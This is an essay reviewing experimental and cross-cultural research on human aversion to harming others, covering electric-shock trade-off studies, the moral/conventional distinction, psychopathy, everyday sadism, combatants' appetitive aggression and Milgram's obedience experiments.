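The finding has held up fairly well. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports an online version in which people only imagined the shocks. They chose the less harmful option in 46 per cent of trials when a stranger would suffer and 37 per cent when they themselves would. Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, found the same preference among 63 people who received real shocks and real money. They also offered a bargain that Crockett had not, in which the participant would suffer the shock and the stranger would get the money. People accepted this less often than any other arrangement.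 Those most reluctant to profit from a stranger's pain were no more willing than anyone else to take shocks so that a stranger would be paid.

If people valued strangers' welfare above their own, they should have been generous in both cases. Instead, they seem particularly reluctant to cause someone else's suffering. Volz and colleagues also included offers in which the stranger would receive both the shocks and the money, and people accepted about as many of these as when they would keep the money themselves. So guilt about profiting cannot be the main explanation. People may be careful with others' bodies because they don't know how much a shock will hurt someone else, much as a driver might take a bend more slowly with a passenger.

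The preference is also easy to disturb. In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* (2025), it effectively vanished when people had to decide whether to cause more shocks to lose less money, rather than to gain more. Giving people oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding, restored the preference and made them more inclined to think of the task as one of harming others. This suggests that the extra consideration people show for strangers depends partly on how they understand what they are doing.

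### Imagined and real temptation

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) tempted people with larger sums in *What we say and what we do*. They gave each of 20 people in Cambridge a £20 note and introduced them to someone who was about to receive 20 electric shocks. Participants could spend up to £1 on each shock to weaken it, and the full £1 cancelled it. A video then showed the victim's hand reacting. The victim was actually working for the experimenters, who had filmed the shocks earlier. At the end, participants could multiply the money they had left by a random number up to ten.

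On average they kept £12.52, and every one of them kept something. Another 26 people, who read a description of the same situation, said they would keep an average of £1.53, and only 7 per cent said they would keep anything. When the researchers described the experiment to 88 others, 74 per cent predicted that people would keep less in the real version than in the imagined one.

This result is weaker evidence against a strong aversion to harming than it first appears, because the multiplication made each pound much more valuable. If every multiple from one to ten was equally likely, a pound in hand was worth about £5.50, so cancelling one shock cost over ten times the 40p that Crockett's participants paid. The average participant still gave up £7.48, which would have become about £41. A person could easily refuse to let a stranger suffer for 40p and agree to it for £5.50, so the two experiments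 are consistent, though the shocks were not identical.

The effect appeared even without real money. FeldmanHall and colleagues ran a version in which 15 people met the victim, felt a sample shock and made all 20 decisions, knowing that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as the people with real money. People gave kinder answers in less vivid versions, and the kindest when they had only a written description. So the contrast is mainly between answering a general question about hurting people for money and facing a series of small, concrete trade-offs. People tend to answer the general question by stating a principle, but when they decide one shock at a time, their aversion to causing pain is one consideration among several.

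The groups were small, and the researchers excluded four people who doubted that the shocks were real. Some of the remaining participants may have had doubts they didn't mention, but those who said they fully or almost fully believed the set-up kept about as much as the rest.

An experiment with live animals had a different result. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) adapted the trolley problem, in which a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one. The researchers gave 192 students a questionnaire about imaginary dilemmas, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*. A week or two later the students came to a laboratory where an electroshock machine was connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The five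 would be shocked unless the student pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. The students did not know that the machine was fake.

About a third of the students who only imagined this scene said they would not press the button, while about a sixth of those who faced it refused. Answers to the earlier questionnaire did not predict who would press, but they did predict how people felt about the decision. Bostyn later tried similar dilemmas with shocks to people and found that imaginary answers partly predicted what people did.

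Students who pressed the button in the mouse experiment gained nothing, and one mouse was harmed instead of five. The result therefore does not show that people are worse than they think, though it is sometimes cited alongside FeldmanHall's experiment as proof of this. People in the laboratory were more willing to harm the one mouse than people who only imagined the choice, perhaps because they could see the other five.

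### What people are averse to

The passer-by might be reluctant to jab a dog herself because she is averse to the act of jabbing, to the dog's pain or to the thought of someone seeing her do it. These usually occur together, and experimenters have tried to separate them.

In a 2012 study, Fiery Cushman and his colleagues asked people to perform pretend violence, such as firing a fake gun into the experimenter's face, after explaining that nobody would get hurt. They measured how much the participants' blood vessels narrowed, which is part of the body's response to threat. The vessels narrowed more in people who performed the pretend violence than in people who watched someone else do it or who made harmless movements needing the same effort. People whose vessels tended to narrow more under stress were also less willing to approve of harming someone in an imaginary dilemma.

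People who know that a gun is fake have no reason to fear for the experimenter, so some of their aversion must be to the act itself. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* explains this by model-free learning, a simple kind of learning in which an action that has led to bad results comes to feel bad in itself, even when the person knows that it is harmless this time. Someone who has been sick after eating oysters, for example, may shudder at a fresh one. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, found that people rely more on this kind of learning when learning to avoid hurting someone else than when learning to protect themselves.

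An aversion of this kind would be largely stable against argument, since people feel it even when they are certain the act is harmless. Practice would probably weaken it, because a feeling that comes from experience can fade with further experience, as it does in a veterinary student by the fiftieth incision. It would also not cover every way of causing suffering. Pressing a button does not resemble violence, and a jailer who lets his prisoners freeze performs no act that could trigger the feeling.

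Other evidence links this resistance to feelings about the victim. In *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others*, people had their brains scanned while they watched a needle pierce someone's hand. More than a month later, they considered dilemmas in which hurting someone would sometimes save others. Those whose brains had responded more strongly in one frontal region were more inclined to reject causing harm. Feelings about the act and about the victim's pain may therefore have a common source. A small study of dementia patients, *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy* (2025), found that weaker aversion to harming others was associated with weaker concern for other people's feelings, but had no clear connection with the ability to plan and control one's actions.

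Drugs can also change this aversion. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* reports that citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, made people more reluctant to accept money for shocks to themselves or to a stranger. It did not change the gap between their reluctance to harm themselves and to harm the stranger. People may therefore avoid hurting others partly out of the same dislike of pain that makes them protect themselves.

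An aversion to the victim's suffering would cover neglect as well as violence, and practice with fake guns should not weaken it. It would depend on noticing the victim. The king who spared the ox and sacrificed a sheep he had not seen was kind by this measure. Concern for victims can also lead people to cause harm, as it may have done with the mice. *Simulating Moral Actions* reports that people who acted out dilemmas with a robotic arm or in virtual reality were more willing to sacrifice one person for several than people who only judged them. One explanation is that, in a simulation, watching victims die affects people more than the act of killing.

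The remaining possible basis, fear of seeming cruel, would be the weakest of the three. It would disappear when nobody was looking, and among people who admired hardness it might even encourage cruelty. Crockett's participants made their choices in secret. She said in AlterNet's *How the Threat of Electric Shocks Gave Fascinating Insight* that the same people kept about 80 per cent of the money when invited to give it to charity. She argued that they would have been generous then too if they had been trying to impress the experimenters. In FeldmanHall's study, people who felt more closely watched did not behave measurably better, though only 15 participants answered that question.

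The charity comparison does not rule out concern for reputation. Keeping one's own money is respectable and giving strangers electric shocks is not, so a participant anxious about his reputation could consistently have kept the money and spared the stranger. Secrecy does not remove concern for self-image either. Someone who would be ashamed to think of himself as cruel has a motive to spare the stranger even in private, which could explain why the stranger's advantage vanished when people stopped seeing the task as one of harming others. But that motive works only in a person who already judges that cruelty is wrong.

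## The judgement that cruelty is wrong, across cultures and without empathy

Since the 1970s, psychologists have used a simple test to tell whether people who say hurting others is wrong are making a moral judgement or merely know that it is against the rules.

### If the teacher allowed it

Elliot Turiel and his colleagues developed the test for children. An experimenter might describe two incidents at a nursery school. In one, a boy talks out of turn. In the other, a boy hits a girl who has done nothing to him. A child will usually say that both boys did wrong. The experimenter then asks whether it would be all right to talk out of turn if the teacher said the school had no rule against it, and asks the same question about hitting.

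Children as young as three say that if a teacher allowed both talking and hitting, talking would be all right but hitting would still be wrong, according to *Psychopaths and blame*. Turiel calls the rule against talking conventional and the rule against hitting moral. For him, people treat a rule as moral if they think no authority can suspend it and it holds in other countries and at other times. They also regard breaking it as more serious than breaking a conventional rule, and they defend it by appealing to harm, rights or justice rather than the school's customs.

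*Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) sums up a quarter of a century of these studies, in which researchers found the same pattern in adults, in children of many nationalities and religions, in autistic children, and in preschool children who had suffered abuse or neglect. This is good evidence that the judgement against unprovoked hitting is stable, because children reach it under very different conditions and keep it when they imagine someone in charge giving permission. It does not show that they are born with it, and Turiel thinks children work out the difference between moral and conventional rules from their dealings with other people.

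On Turiel's test, some people give the moral answers about acts that hurt nobody. Children in traditional Arab villages in Israel mostly did so about mixed bathing and calling a teacher by his first name. Poorer people in Brazil and the United States thought it seriously wrong to clean a toilet with the national flag, even in private. So the test can show that someone holds a judgement firmly, but not that he holds it out of concern for a victim.

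### Flogging a drunken sailor

Kelly and colleagues noticed that the harms in these studies were all playground harms, such as pulling hair or pushing someone off a swing, even when the participants were psychopathic murderers in prison. They gave a wider range of cases to 1,635 adult volunteers online. In one, an officer on a cargo ship 300 years ago gives a sailor five lashes for being drunk on watch, at a time when almost everyone thought this an appropriate punishment. In the matching case, an officer on an American ship does the same in 2004. Each volunteer read two versions of a single case and said whether the act in each was OK and how bad it was.

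Many people said that the flogging had been OK 300 years ago but not in 2004. The difference was smaller for slavery. 11 per cent of people said it had been OK in ancient Greece and Rome, and 7 per cent said it had been OK in the American South. In six other cases the researchers varied whether a law or a superior allowed the act.

| Case | Said it was OK when allowed | Said it was OK when forbidden |
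|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse of commandos in training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive boy | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abuse of prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Kelly and colleagues concluded that a substantial number of people do not treat rules against harm as moral in Turiel's sense. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, because when an act was forbidden, the person who did it was also breaking a law or disobeying an order. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a teacher spanking a boy who keeps hitting other children, but who thinks teachers should obey the law, will accept the spanking where it is legal and reject it where it is illegal, without changing her opinion about causing pain.

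A better measure is the share of people who still refused to call an act OK when an authority allowed it. This was 85 per cent for the abuse of prisoners and 78 per cent for whipping. It was only 42 per cent for the commandos, but they had presumably volunteered for the unit, and in the story most people in the military thought the training useful. The hitting result is the most awkward for Turiel, because the case resembles the ones that small children condemn. The order in which people read the two versions changed the answers in all but three cases, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

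Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza (2009) replied with a modified version of the experiment in *The morality of harm*, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly answered them in *On the Morality of Harm*. In *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, Piazza and Sousa (2016) restate the criticism that many of the volunteers thought the harms were justified as punishment or training. They propose that people think a harm is wrong everywhere, whatever an authority says, when they see it as an injustice that violates someone's basic rights.

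If cruelty means causing suffering without a justification that the judge accepts, this proposal is close to a claim about cruelty. On that definition, a volunteer who accepted flogging as naval discipline did not regard it as cruel. His answer shows that people disagree about what justifies pain, and perhaps that they rely on the customs of the time to decide.

### Wrongs that are far away or long ago

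People are unlikely to think a man who beats his wife without provocation is disciplining her fairly, so acts like this make a better test. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015), Fessler, Barrett, Kanovsky and ten co-authors studied city-dwellers in California, people in a town in western Ukraine, and members of five small-scale societies in Bolivia, Ecuador, Fiji, Indonesia and Papua New Guinea, with between 30 and 49 participants in each place. Participants rated seven wrongs, including the wife-beating, a rape, a theft and a false rumour, on a five-point scale from extremely bad to extremely good. They then rated each act again, supposing that local leaders had said it was not bad, that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away.

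The team theorised that condemning a wrongdoer risks retaliation from him or his friends, and that the main reward is a good reputation among people nearby. Evolution should therefore have made people mind less about distant wrongs and about wrongs that their own leaders tolerate. People in all seven societies did rate distant and long-past acts as less wrong. Approval by leaders softened the ratings significantly in four societies, with a similar but weaker trend in the other three.

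Piazza and Sousa reanalysed the same answers, counting how often people who had first called an act bad stopped doing so. Depending on the society and the question, 77 to 98 per cent of answers stayed on the bad side of the scale. The lowest figure came from the Tsimane of Bolivia, when they were asked about acts that had happened long ago.

Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, replied that they had never predicted that people would find distant wrongs acceptable, only that such wrongs would trouble them less. On average, people who judged an act less harshly outnumbered those who judged it more harshly by more than four to one when leaders approved of it, more than nine to one when it happened long ago, and more than eleven to one when it happened far away. Piazza and Sousa found a much narrower gap among answers that still rated the act as bad,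 with 16 per cent moving from "extremely bad" to "bad" and 10 per cent moving the other way.

Both sides can be right, because one measures whether people judge the act wrong and the other measures how strongly. Most people in every society still judged it wrong, but a good many did so less strongly when the victim was far away. Piazza and Sousa suggest that the few who stopped judging it wrong may have assumed that the leaders knew something more, such as why the man had hit his wife. This is plausible, but the same explanation could be given for any reversal unless participants are asked whether they still see an injustice, and nobody asked them.

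*Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* (Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in Seoul. The researchers interviewed 52 people on the streets of Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles about six of the seven wrongs, leaving out the rape. On a nine-point scale, where 1 was extremely bad and 5 was neutral, the average rating at home was 1.98 in Los Angeles and 2.01 in Seoul. In Los Angeles the average rose most, to 2.43, when leaders approved. In Seoul it rose most, to 2.64, for acts long ago. These changes are reliable, but the averages stay well on the bad side. People in Seoul judged the wife-beater about as harshly as people in Los Angeles did, although they expected his neighbours to think less badly of him.

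These averages cover both cruel acts and ordinary dishonesty, so they are evidence about unjust harm in general. The wife-beating and the rape are the only acts in the set that most people would readily call cruel.

### Accidents and excuses

Cruelty involves causing suffering knowingly, so a society that judged accidents as harshly as deliberate harm would not be condemning cruelty as such. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) examined how 322 people in ten societies judged intentional and accidental acts. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and gardeners, and the other two were Los Angeles and a Ukrainian town. Participants heard about someone who hit a person, poisoned a village well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions he acted on purpose or had a motive, and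 in others he acted by accident or had a reason not to do it.

Overall, the odds of a rating one step harsher were about five times as high for the deliberate or motivated versions. The difference was largest in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian town, and was not significant overall among the Himba, herders in Namibia, or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. Anthropologists have reported that custom in Yasawa's part of the Pacific discourages people from speculating about why others act as they do.

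The researchers also asked about excuses for hitting someone. People in all ten societies excused, or largely excused, a man who hit someone in self-defence or because he had to get at a bucket to put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes, such as breaking up a fight that turns out to be play, were strong excuses in Los Angeles but not excuses at all on Yasawa.

Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* comments that a concern with intentions can be universal and still take different forms in different places. That seems fair, because even on Yasawa, where people judged the deliberate and accidental versions similarly, they excused self-defence. They therefore cared about at least some of a person's reasons for hitting.

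One of the excuses bears on the dispute about sentiment. A man hits a weak person because he believes that toughening people up is praiseworthy, although the rest of his community disagrees. In no society did this belief count in his favour. Barrett and colleagues suggest that this may be because people everywhere, or nearly everywhere, treat morality as at least somewhat objective. Blackburn could accept the finding without the explanation, since he also refuses to excuse a man for sincerely approving of cruelty. But Barrett and colleagues did not test a case in which the whole village admired such beatings, which would be closer to Blackburn's imaginary society of harsh parents.

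All ten societies rated deliberate hitting with no excuse among the worst kinds of hitting. This is the most direct evidence that people everywhere disapprove of unprovoked harm, although hitting somebody once is much less severe than torture.

### Knowing that it is wrong without minding

A person can condemn torture in a distant prison while feeling almost nothing. This does not show whether someone who had never been troubled by other people's suffering could reach the same judgement. The closest test comes from people with psychopathy, a personality pattern that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor self-control, and little empathy or guilt.

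In 1995 the psychologist James Blair suggested that most people have a built-in response to signs of distress, much as many animals stop attacking an opponent that shows submission. On his account, a boy who is hitting another child feels bad and stops when the child cries. After this happens often enough, hitting seems bad to him in itself, whatever the teacher says. Talking out of turn makes nobody cry, so he still sees it as only against school rules. Blair thought that psychopaths lack this response to distress and so never learn to tell the two kinds of rule apart.

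He gave Turiel's test to a small group of psychopaths in custody, and they failed to separate moral rules from conventional ones. But *Psychopaths and blame* reports that they tended to say that no transgression was acceptable, no matter who allowed it. If they had thought of hitting as merely against the rules, they should have said that permission made it acceptable. Prisoners who want to look reformed have an obvious motive to condemn everything.

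Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues tried to remove the effect of that motive in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (2012). They made 109 prisoners choose which acts were moral wrongs and which were wrongs of other kinds, so the prisoners could not condemn every act alike. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, though some components of psychopathy did, as did some variables unrelated to it. The study was larger and better designed than Blair's, and it counts against the view that psychopaths cannot make the distinction.

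*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies of psychopathy and moral judgement, covering 4,376 people. People with more psychopathic traits made slightly more unusual moral judgements. The correlation was 0.14, so differences in psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the differences in judgement. Even this may be too high, because the correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, a figure that could easily be due to chance.

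The analysis has less to do with cruelty than its title suggests, and it does not include Turiel's test. Most of the studies used dilemmas in which killing one person would save several, and the analysis counted willingness to kill the one as the psychopathic answer, though many philosophers with normal feelings would give it too. Other studies scored how sophisticated people's reasons were when they discussed questions such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife.

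A smaller but more relevant part of the analysis covers studies that asked people how much concerns such as harm, loyalty and purity matter to their moral judgements. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm, with a correlation of −0.26. They also gave somewhat less weight to most of the other concerns.

A narrower form of Blair's idea still has support. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the usual dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything. When participants from the general public were asked separately about causing physical harm and causing emotional distress, psychopathic traits did affect their judgements. Those with stronger traits also reported more threatening and bullying. These cases are milder than a study of prisoners would have included, but the questions are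 closer to Blair's theory.

Someone can also know what society condemns without condemning it himself. Hare called this the "inverted commas" use of a moral word, as when a man says that gambling is "wrong" and means only that respectable people think so. A study described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on dilemmas, tried to separate the two by asking some participants whether they found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their grasp of what society accepts and in their own standards. A prisoner who answers Turiel's test correctly might therefore judge hitting wrong himself, or might only have learned which acts other people say no teacher can permit.

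Nichols (2002), in *Norms with feeling*, argues that Blair's account of how emotion produces moral judgement is inadequate. In his view, people learn rules from those around them and treat a rule as moral when the forbidden act also upsets them. A toddler who cries when a playmate cries has the feeling but may not have learned the rule yet. Nichols found that American children judged disgusting breaches of table manners much as they judge hitting, as serious, wrong whatever the authorities say, and wrong everywhere. College students agreed, except that they did not think the breaches were wrong everywhere. Kelly and colleagues tested the theory with funeral rites in which mourners eat part of a dead relative. They found that 74 per cent of their volunteers accepted this in a foreign culture but only 56 per cent accepted it in northern California. Strong revulsion evidently does not always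 make people apply a rule to everyone.

If Nichols is right, psychopaths ought to treat the rule against hitting as conventional, and Aharoni's result suggests that many do not. But the judgement that cruelty is wrong may still depend on feeling. A psychopath could learn from other people that tormenting someone is wrong, just as a colour-blind man can learn that ripe tomatoes are red from people who can see the colour. Psychopaths' answers therefore show that an individual can acquire the judgement without much feeling, but not whether a society in which nobody minded suffering would ever have arrived at it.

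### Whose suffering, and what provocation

Anyone who learns from other people that cruelty is wrong also learns the limits they put on that judgement. Anthropologists' accounts of many societies give some idea of those limits. In *Is It Good to Cooperate*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched the records of 60 societies, more than 600 sources according to Quartz's *the seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*. They looked for moral attitudes to helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's possessions. Every moral attitude they found to these was favourable, and most of the seven appeared in most of the societies.

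This is impressive evidence of shared rules about cooperation, and people sometimes cite it as proof of a universal morality, but none of the seven rules forbids cruelty. Curry and colleagues deliberately leave out "care" as a separate moral category because they think it lumps together kinds of helping with different origins. A society could follow all seven rules and still torture its prisoners. The researchers did not look for rules about suffering, so their study is not evidence that such rules are rare. It does suggest that people expect kindness most reliably towards those they cooperate with.

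Other figures that Curry and colleagues collected point the same way. Among societies with usable records, loyalty to the local community was at least moderate in 77 of 83, and loyalty to the wider society was at least moderate in 60 of 84. Loyalty affects whose pain people notice, though it is not the same as sparing people pain.

Revenge shows how differently societies understand provocation. Of 80 societies with records on the subject, 48 prescribed revenge. In another sample, 90 of 168 regarded vengeance by a kin group as legitimate, and 38 of them regarded it as a moral duty. Barrett and colleagues mention that some societies hold a whole kin group responsible for what one member does. In such societies, a man may be a proper target for something his cousin did. An outsider would say that the victim had done nothing and the avengers would say that his family had provoked them, but both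 could sincerely condemn unprovoked violence.

The judgement closest to universal is that it is wrong to hurt a member of one's own community deliberately and for no reason. Three-year-olds hold it even when a teacher permits the harm, people in all ten of the societies Barrett studied share it, and many psychopathic prisoners can at least identify it. Societies differ over which reasons are good enough to justify harm, and over whether an injury by a relative counts as provocation. Distance usually weakens the condemnation without removing it.

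This evidence does not cover the dog tied to the fence. The victims in Fessler's and Barrett's stories were all people, and of Curry's seven rules, the one about possessions would protect a dog only if it belonged to somebody else. The case that people everywhere would condemn the man with the stick is therefore much weaker than the case that they would condemn a man who beat his neighbour for fun.

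## Cruelty that people enjoy, obey or approve

A torturer may feel no aversion to hurting his victim, may feel it and carry on regardless, or may believe that what he is doing isn't cruel. Each possibility would mean something different for human nature. The evidence for them comes from people who enjoy hurting others, people who do it because they have orders, and people who do it because they think it is right.

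### Festivals of cruelty

In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Friedrich Nietzsche wrote, "Without cruelty there is no festival." He wanted to explain why creditors in the ancient world would accept a debtor's pain in place of the money he owed. He argued that the pleasure of making someone suffer made up for the loss. He thought people had once been open about this pleasure, and that later generations became ashamed of it but still felt it. In his account, the guilty conscience began when people who could no longer hurt others turned their cruelty on themselves.

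Nietzsche supported this story mostly with anecdotes and guesses about the distant past. Victor Nell's *Cruelty's rewards* traces the pleasure of cruelty to hunting. Catching large prey is exhausting and dangerous, so Nell argues that natural selection made predators find it exciting. He thinks the signs of success, which are the prey's terror, struggles, blood and cries, became rewards in themselves. Chimpanzees scream with excitement as they tear a monkey apart, and on his account human hunters inherited something similar. But nobody can be cruel without understanding that others feel pain, an ability Nell dates to *Homo erectus*, about 1.5 million years ago. From then on, he argues, men could use other people's pain to punish rivals and display their power, which helped them survive and reproduce.

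On this theory, a taste for cruelty could be widespread even though most people never show it. Nell says it could lie dormant for a person's whole life if the right circumstances never arose.

The link with hunting is the weakest part of Nell's argument. He supports it with bonobos, which are more peaceable than chimpanzees and, he says, do not hunt monkeys. Two years after he wrote, researchers in the Congo reported that bonobos do hunt them. Kosloff, Greenberg and Solomon (2006), in *Considering the roles of affect and culture*, deny that hostile violence is rewarding in itself. They think people enjoy it when their culture gives it a meaning, such as a heroic triumph over evil. Ainslie (2006), in *Cruelty may be a self-control device against sympathy*, distinguishes the thrill of hunting or battle from the savouring of a victim's suffering. His title suggests that people may savour suffering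 as a way to control their own sympathy, an explanation Nell did not consider. If that is right, cruel people must have some sympathy to control.

### Muffin, Ike and Tootsie

In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) offered 71 psychology students a choice of four unpleasant jobs: killing live pill bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring the pain of ice water. The killing machine was a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching noise. The bugs sat in cups labelled with their names, Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. The students did not know that a barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

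Nineteen students chose to kill the bugs, 19 to help kill them, 24 to clean the toilets and 9 to endure the ice water. Beforehand they had filled in a questionnaire with items such as "Hurting people is exciting". Higher scorers tended to choose the crueller jobs, and the odds of choosing to kill roughly doubled with each standard deviation on the scale. This link was statistically significant only after the researchers allowed for the students' sex and any fear of bugs. Among high scorers, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure than those who did not.

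Many kind people kill insects at home, and some participants may have preferred spending a minute killing insects in a coffee grinder to scrubbing a toilet, so the result does not show that over half the students were sadists.

In the second experiment, another 71 students played a computer game against a supposedly human opponent, in which the faster player could blast the loser with noise. The opponent, who did not exist, always chose not to blast them. Students who scored high on sadism, psychopathy or narcissism gave stronger blasts than others. The experimenters made 39 of the students count letters in a page of nonsense before every blast. In this group, sadism was the only one of these dark traits that correlated with working for the chance to hurt the opponent. The correlation was 0.40, but it narrowly missed the usual standard of significance once the researchers allowed for the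 other traits.

Later work on larger groups supports the main finding. *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (2019) reports eight studies of 2,255 people, in which those with sadistic traits were more aggressive whether or not the target had provoked them. They enjoyed the aggression only to the extent that they believed the target had suffered, and they felt worse afterwards. Unlike callous people, who might not notice pain, these people notice it and like it.

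It is hard to say how many people are like this. Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, cite an estimate that about 7 per cent of students admit to sadistic tendencies, but note that the true figure may be higher because people are embarrassed to admit them. They add that people who score high on the questionnaires do not always behave like sadists. Two of them helped run *Those who (enjoy to) hurt* (2024), in which 120 people in the Netherlands did both the bug-grinding and the noise-blasting tasks. *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 11 per cent felt more pleasure after grinding bugs than before, and 20 per cent did after blasting noise. Coldhearted people enjoyed the grinding more but did not grind more bugs.

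It isn't clear that sadism is a separate trait. Blötner and Mokros (2023), in *The next distinction without a difference*, argued that questionnaires for sadism and for psychopathy measure much the same thing, and a replication a year later supported this. Lobbestael and colleagues describe other analyses in which pleasure does distinguish sadism. If Blötner and Mokros are right, everyday sadists are mostly people who care little about others, and research on callousness had already given us some idea of how many such people there are.

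But boredom can bring out malice even in people who are not especially callous. *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression* (Pfattheicher, Lazarevic and colleagues, 2021) reports nine studies. Young (2022), in *People behave more sadistically when they're bored*, describes one in which 129 people sat alone with three named maggots and a grinder while they watched either 20 minutes of a waterfall or a documentary about the Alps. Thirteen ground at least one maggot, and 12 of them had watched the waterfall. In later experiments, people could cut a stranger's pay. When they could also raise it, boredom led only those with sadistic traits to cut more, but when they could not raise it, boredom had this effect even on people at the bottom of the sadism scale.

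Ordinary people can be petty when they have nothing else to do, but about nine in ten left the maggots alone. These experiments suggest that the aversion to causing harm is weak or reversed in a minority and moderately strong in most people. They provide almost no evidence about moral judgement, since someone who enjoys hurting others may still know that it is wrong.

### What former fighters say

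We can learn little about war from studies of students using coffee grinders. Thomas Elbert, a German psychologist, and his colleagues have asked former fighters in several countries how it felt to commit violence. The researchers use the term "appetitive aggression" for violence that people find exciting for its own sake.

*Combat high or traumatic stress* reports the answers of 95 former combatants. Nearly three quarters said beating a strong opponent had been more enjoyable than beating a weak one. That enjoyment seems closer to sport than to cruelty, and Nell's definition of cruelty excludes pain that results from trying to defeat an enemy. But almost half said it had been exciting to make an opponent really suffer, and about three in ten said the sight of a victim's blood had made the fighting more enjoyable. Nine said they had harmed people just because they wanted to.

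Fighters do not seem to start out enjoying violence. *Growing up in armed groups* reports that former child soldiers found violence frightening at first, then normal, and finally exciting. *Appetitive Aggression in Women* found the same pleasure in female fighters, and concluded that it probably depends more on how much violence someone has committed than on their sex. *Perpetuating the cycle of violence in South African low-income communities* found that young men who had been victims of violence were more attracted to it. These last two findings are correlations, so people who already liked violence may have sought out more of it. The child soldiers' account is harder to explain that way, because they remembered being afraid.

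*Treating Traumatized Offenders and Veterans by Means of Narrative Exposure Therapy*, based on a sample of more than 1,600 former combatants and child soldiers, says that armed groups break down recruits' moral standards through initiation rites and by dehumanising the enemy. Commanders would probably not need these methods if recruits had no reluctance to kill. The reluctance may also return. *Psychology of war helps to explain atrocities* reports that, among perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide, those who had lived longer in ordinary society before their arrest scored lower on aggression but had more symptoms of trauma.

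Elbert, in *Lust for violence*, calls appetitive aggression a fundamental part of human nature. Under Machery's definition, both this aggression and the aversion it overcomes could be part of human nature, if both evolved and both are common. But the interviews better support the claim that many people can acquire this taste in war than the claim that everyone already has it. The judgement against such aggression seems to outlast the aversion. *Appetitive Aggression as a Resilience Factor against Trauma Disorders*, a study of German veterans of the Second World War, says that people still frown on talk of a lust to kill, however common that lust is among soldiers.

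### Four hundred and fifty volts

People also hurt others without any sign of enjoying it. Nell treats it as established that situations can easily overwhelm people's values, citing the psychologist Stanley Milgram among others. In 1961 Milgram began inviting men from around New Haven to Yale University for what he said was a study of memory. An experimenter told each man to give another volunteer an electric shock for each mistake in a word test, and to raise the shock by 15 volts each time, up to 450. The other volunteer was an actor and received no shocks. In the version that Milgram published in 1963, the actor pounded on the wall at 300 volts and soon afterwards stopped answering. Twenty-six of the 40 men went on to 450 volts.

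Many participants sweated, trembled, stammered or dug their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 had fits of nervous laughter. Several protested while they went on pressing the switches. Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009, stopping everyone at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Of his 40 participants, 28 were ready to go further, compared with 33 of 40 in the version of Milgram's experiment where the victim could be heard protesting.

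Milgram ran more than twenty variations, and the result depended heavily on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switch while the participant helped | 37 of 40 |
| Victim in another room, pounding on the wall | 26 of 40 |
| Victim in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant had to hold the victim's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Two fellow volunteers, both actors, refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
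| Participant chose the level himself | 1 of 40 |
| Two experimenters gave opposite orders | 0 of 20 |

When the men could choose the shock level, nearly all kept it low, so few of them can have come to Yale wanting to be cruel. They also obeyed less when the victim was closer, as Mencius's king would have. The table seems to show a real aversion that strong pressure often overcame. Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Gina Perry combined 21 of the variations in 2014 and found that about 43 per cent of participants had gone on to the maximum shock. The usually quoted figure of 65 per cent comes from the 1963 version.

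Perry also worked through Milgram's archive at Yale. In 2020 she and her colleagues published an analysis by Milgram's assistant comparing participants who fully believed they were hurting the victim with those who had doubts. In 18 of 23 variations, the believers gave weaker shocks on average. If some of the men went to 450 volts because they suspected a trick, the experiment exaggerates how easily people can be made to hurt someone. However, Milgram asked participants what they had believed only after the experiment, and men who were ashamed of having gone to the end had a good reason to remember having doubts.

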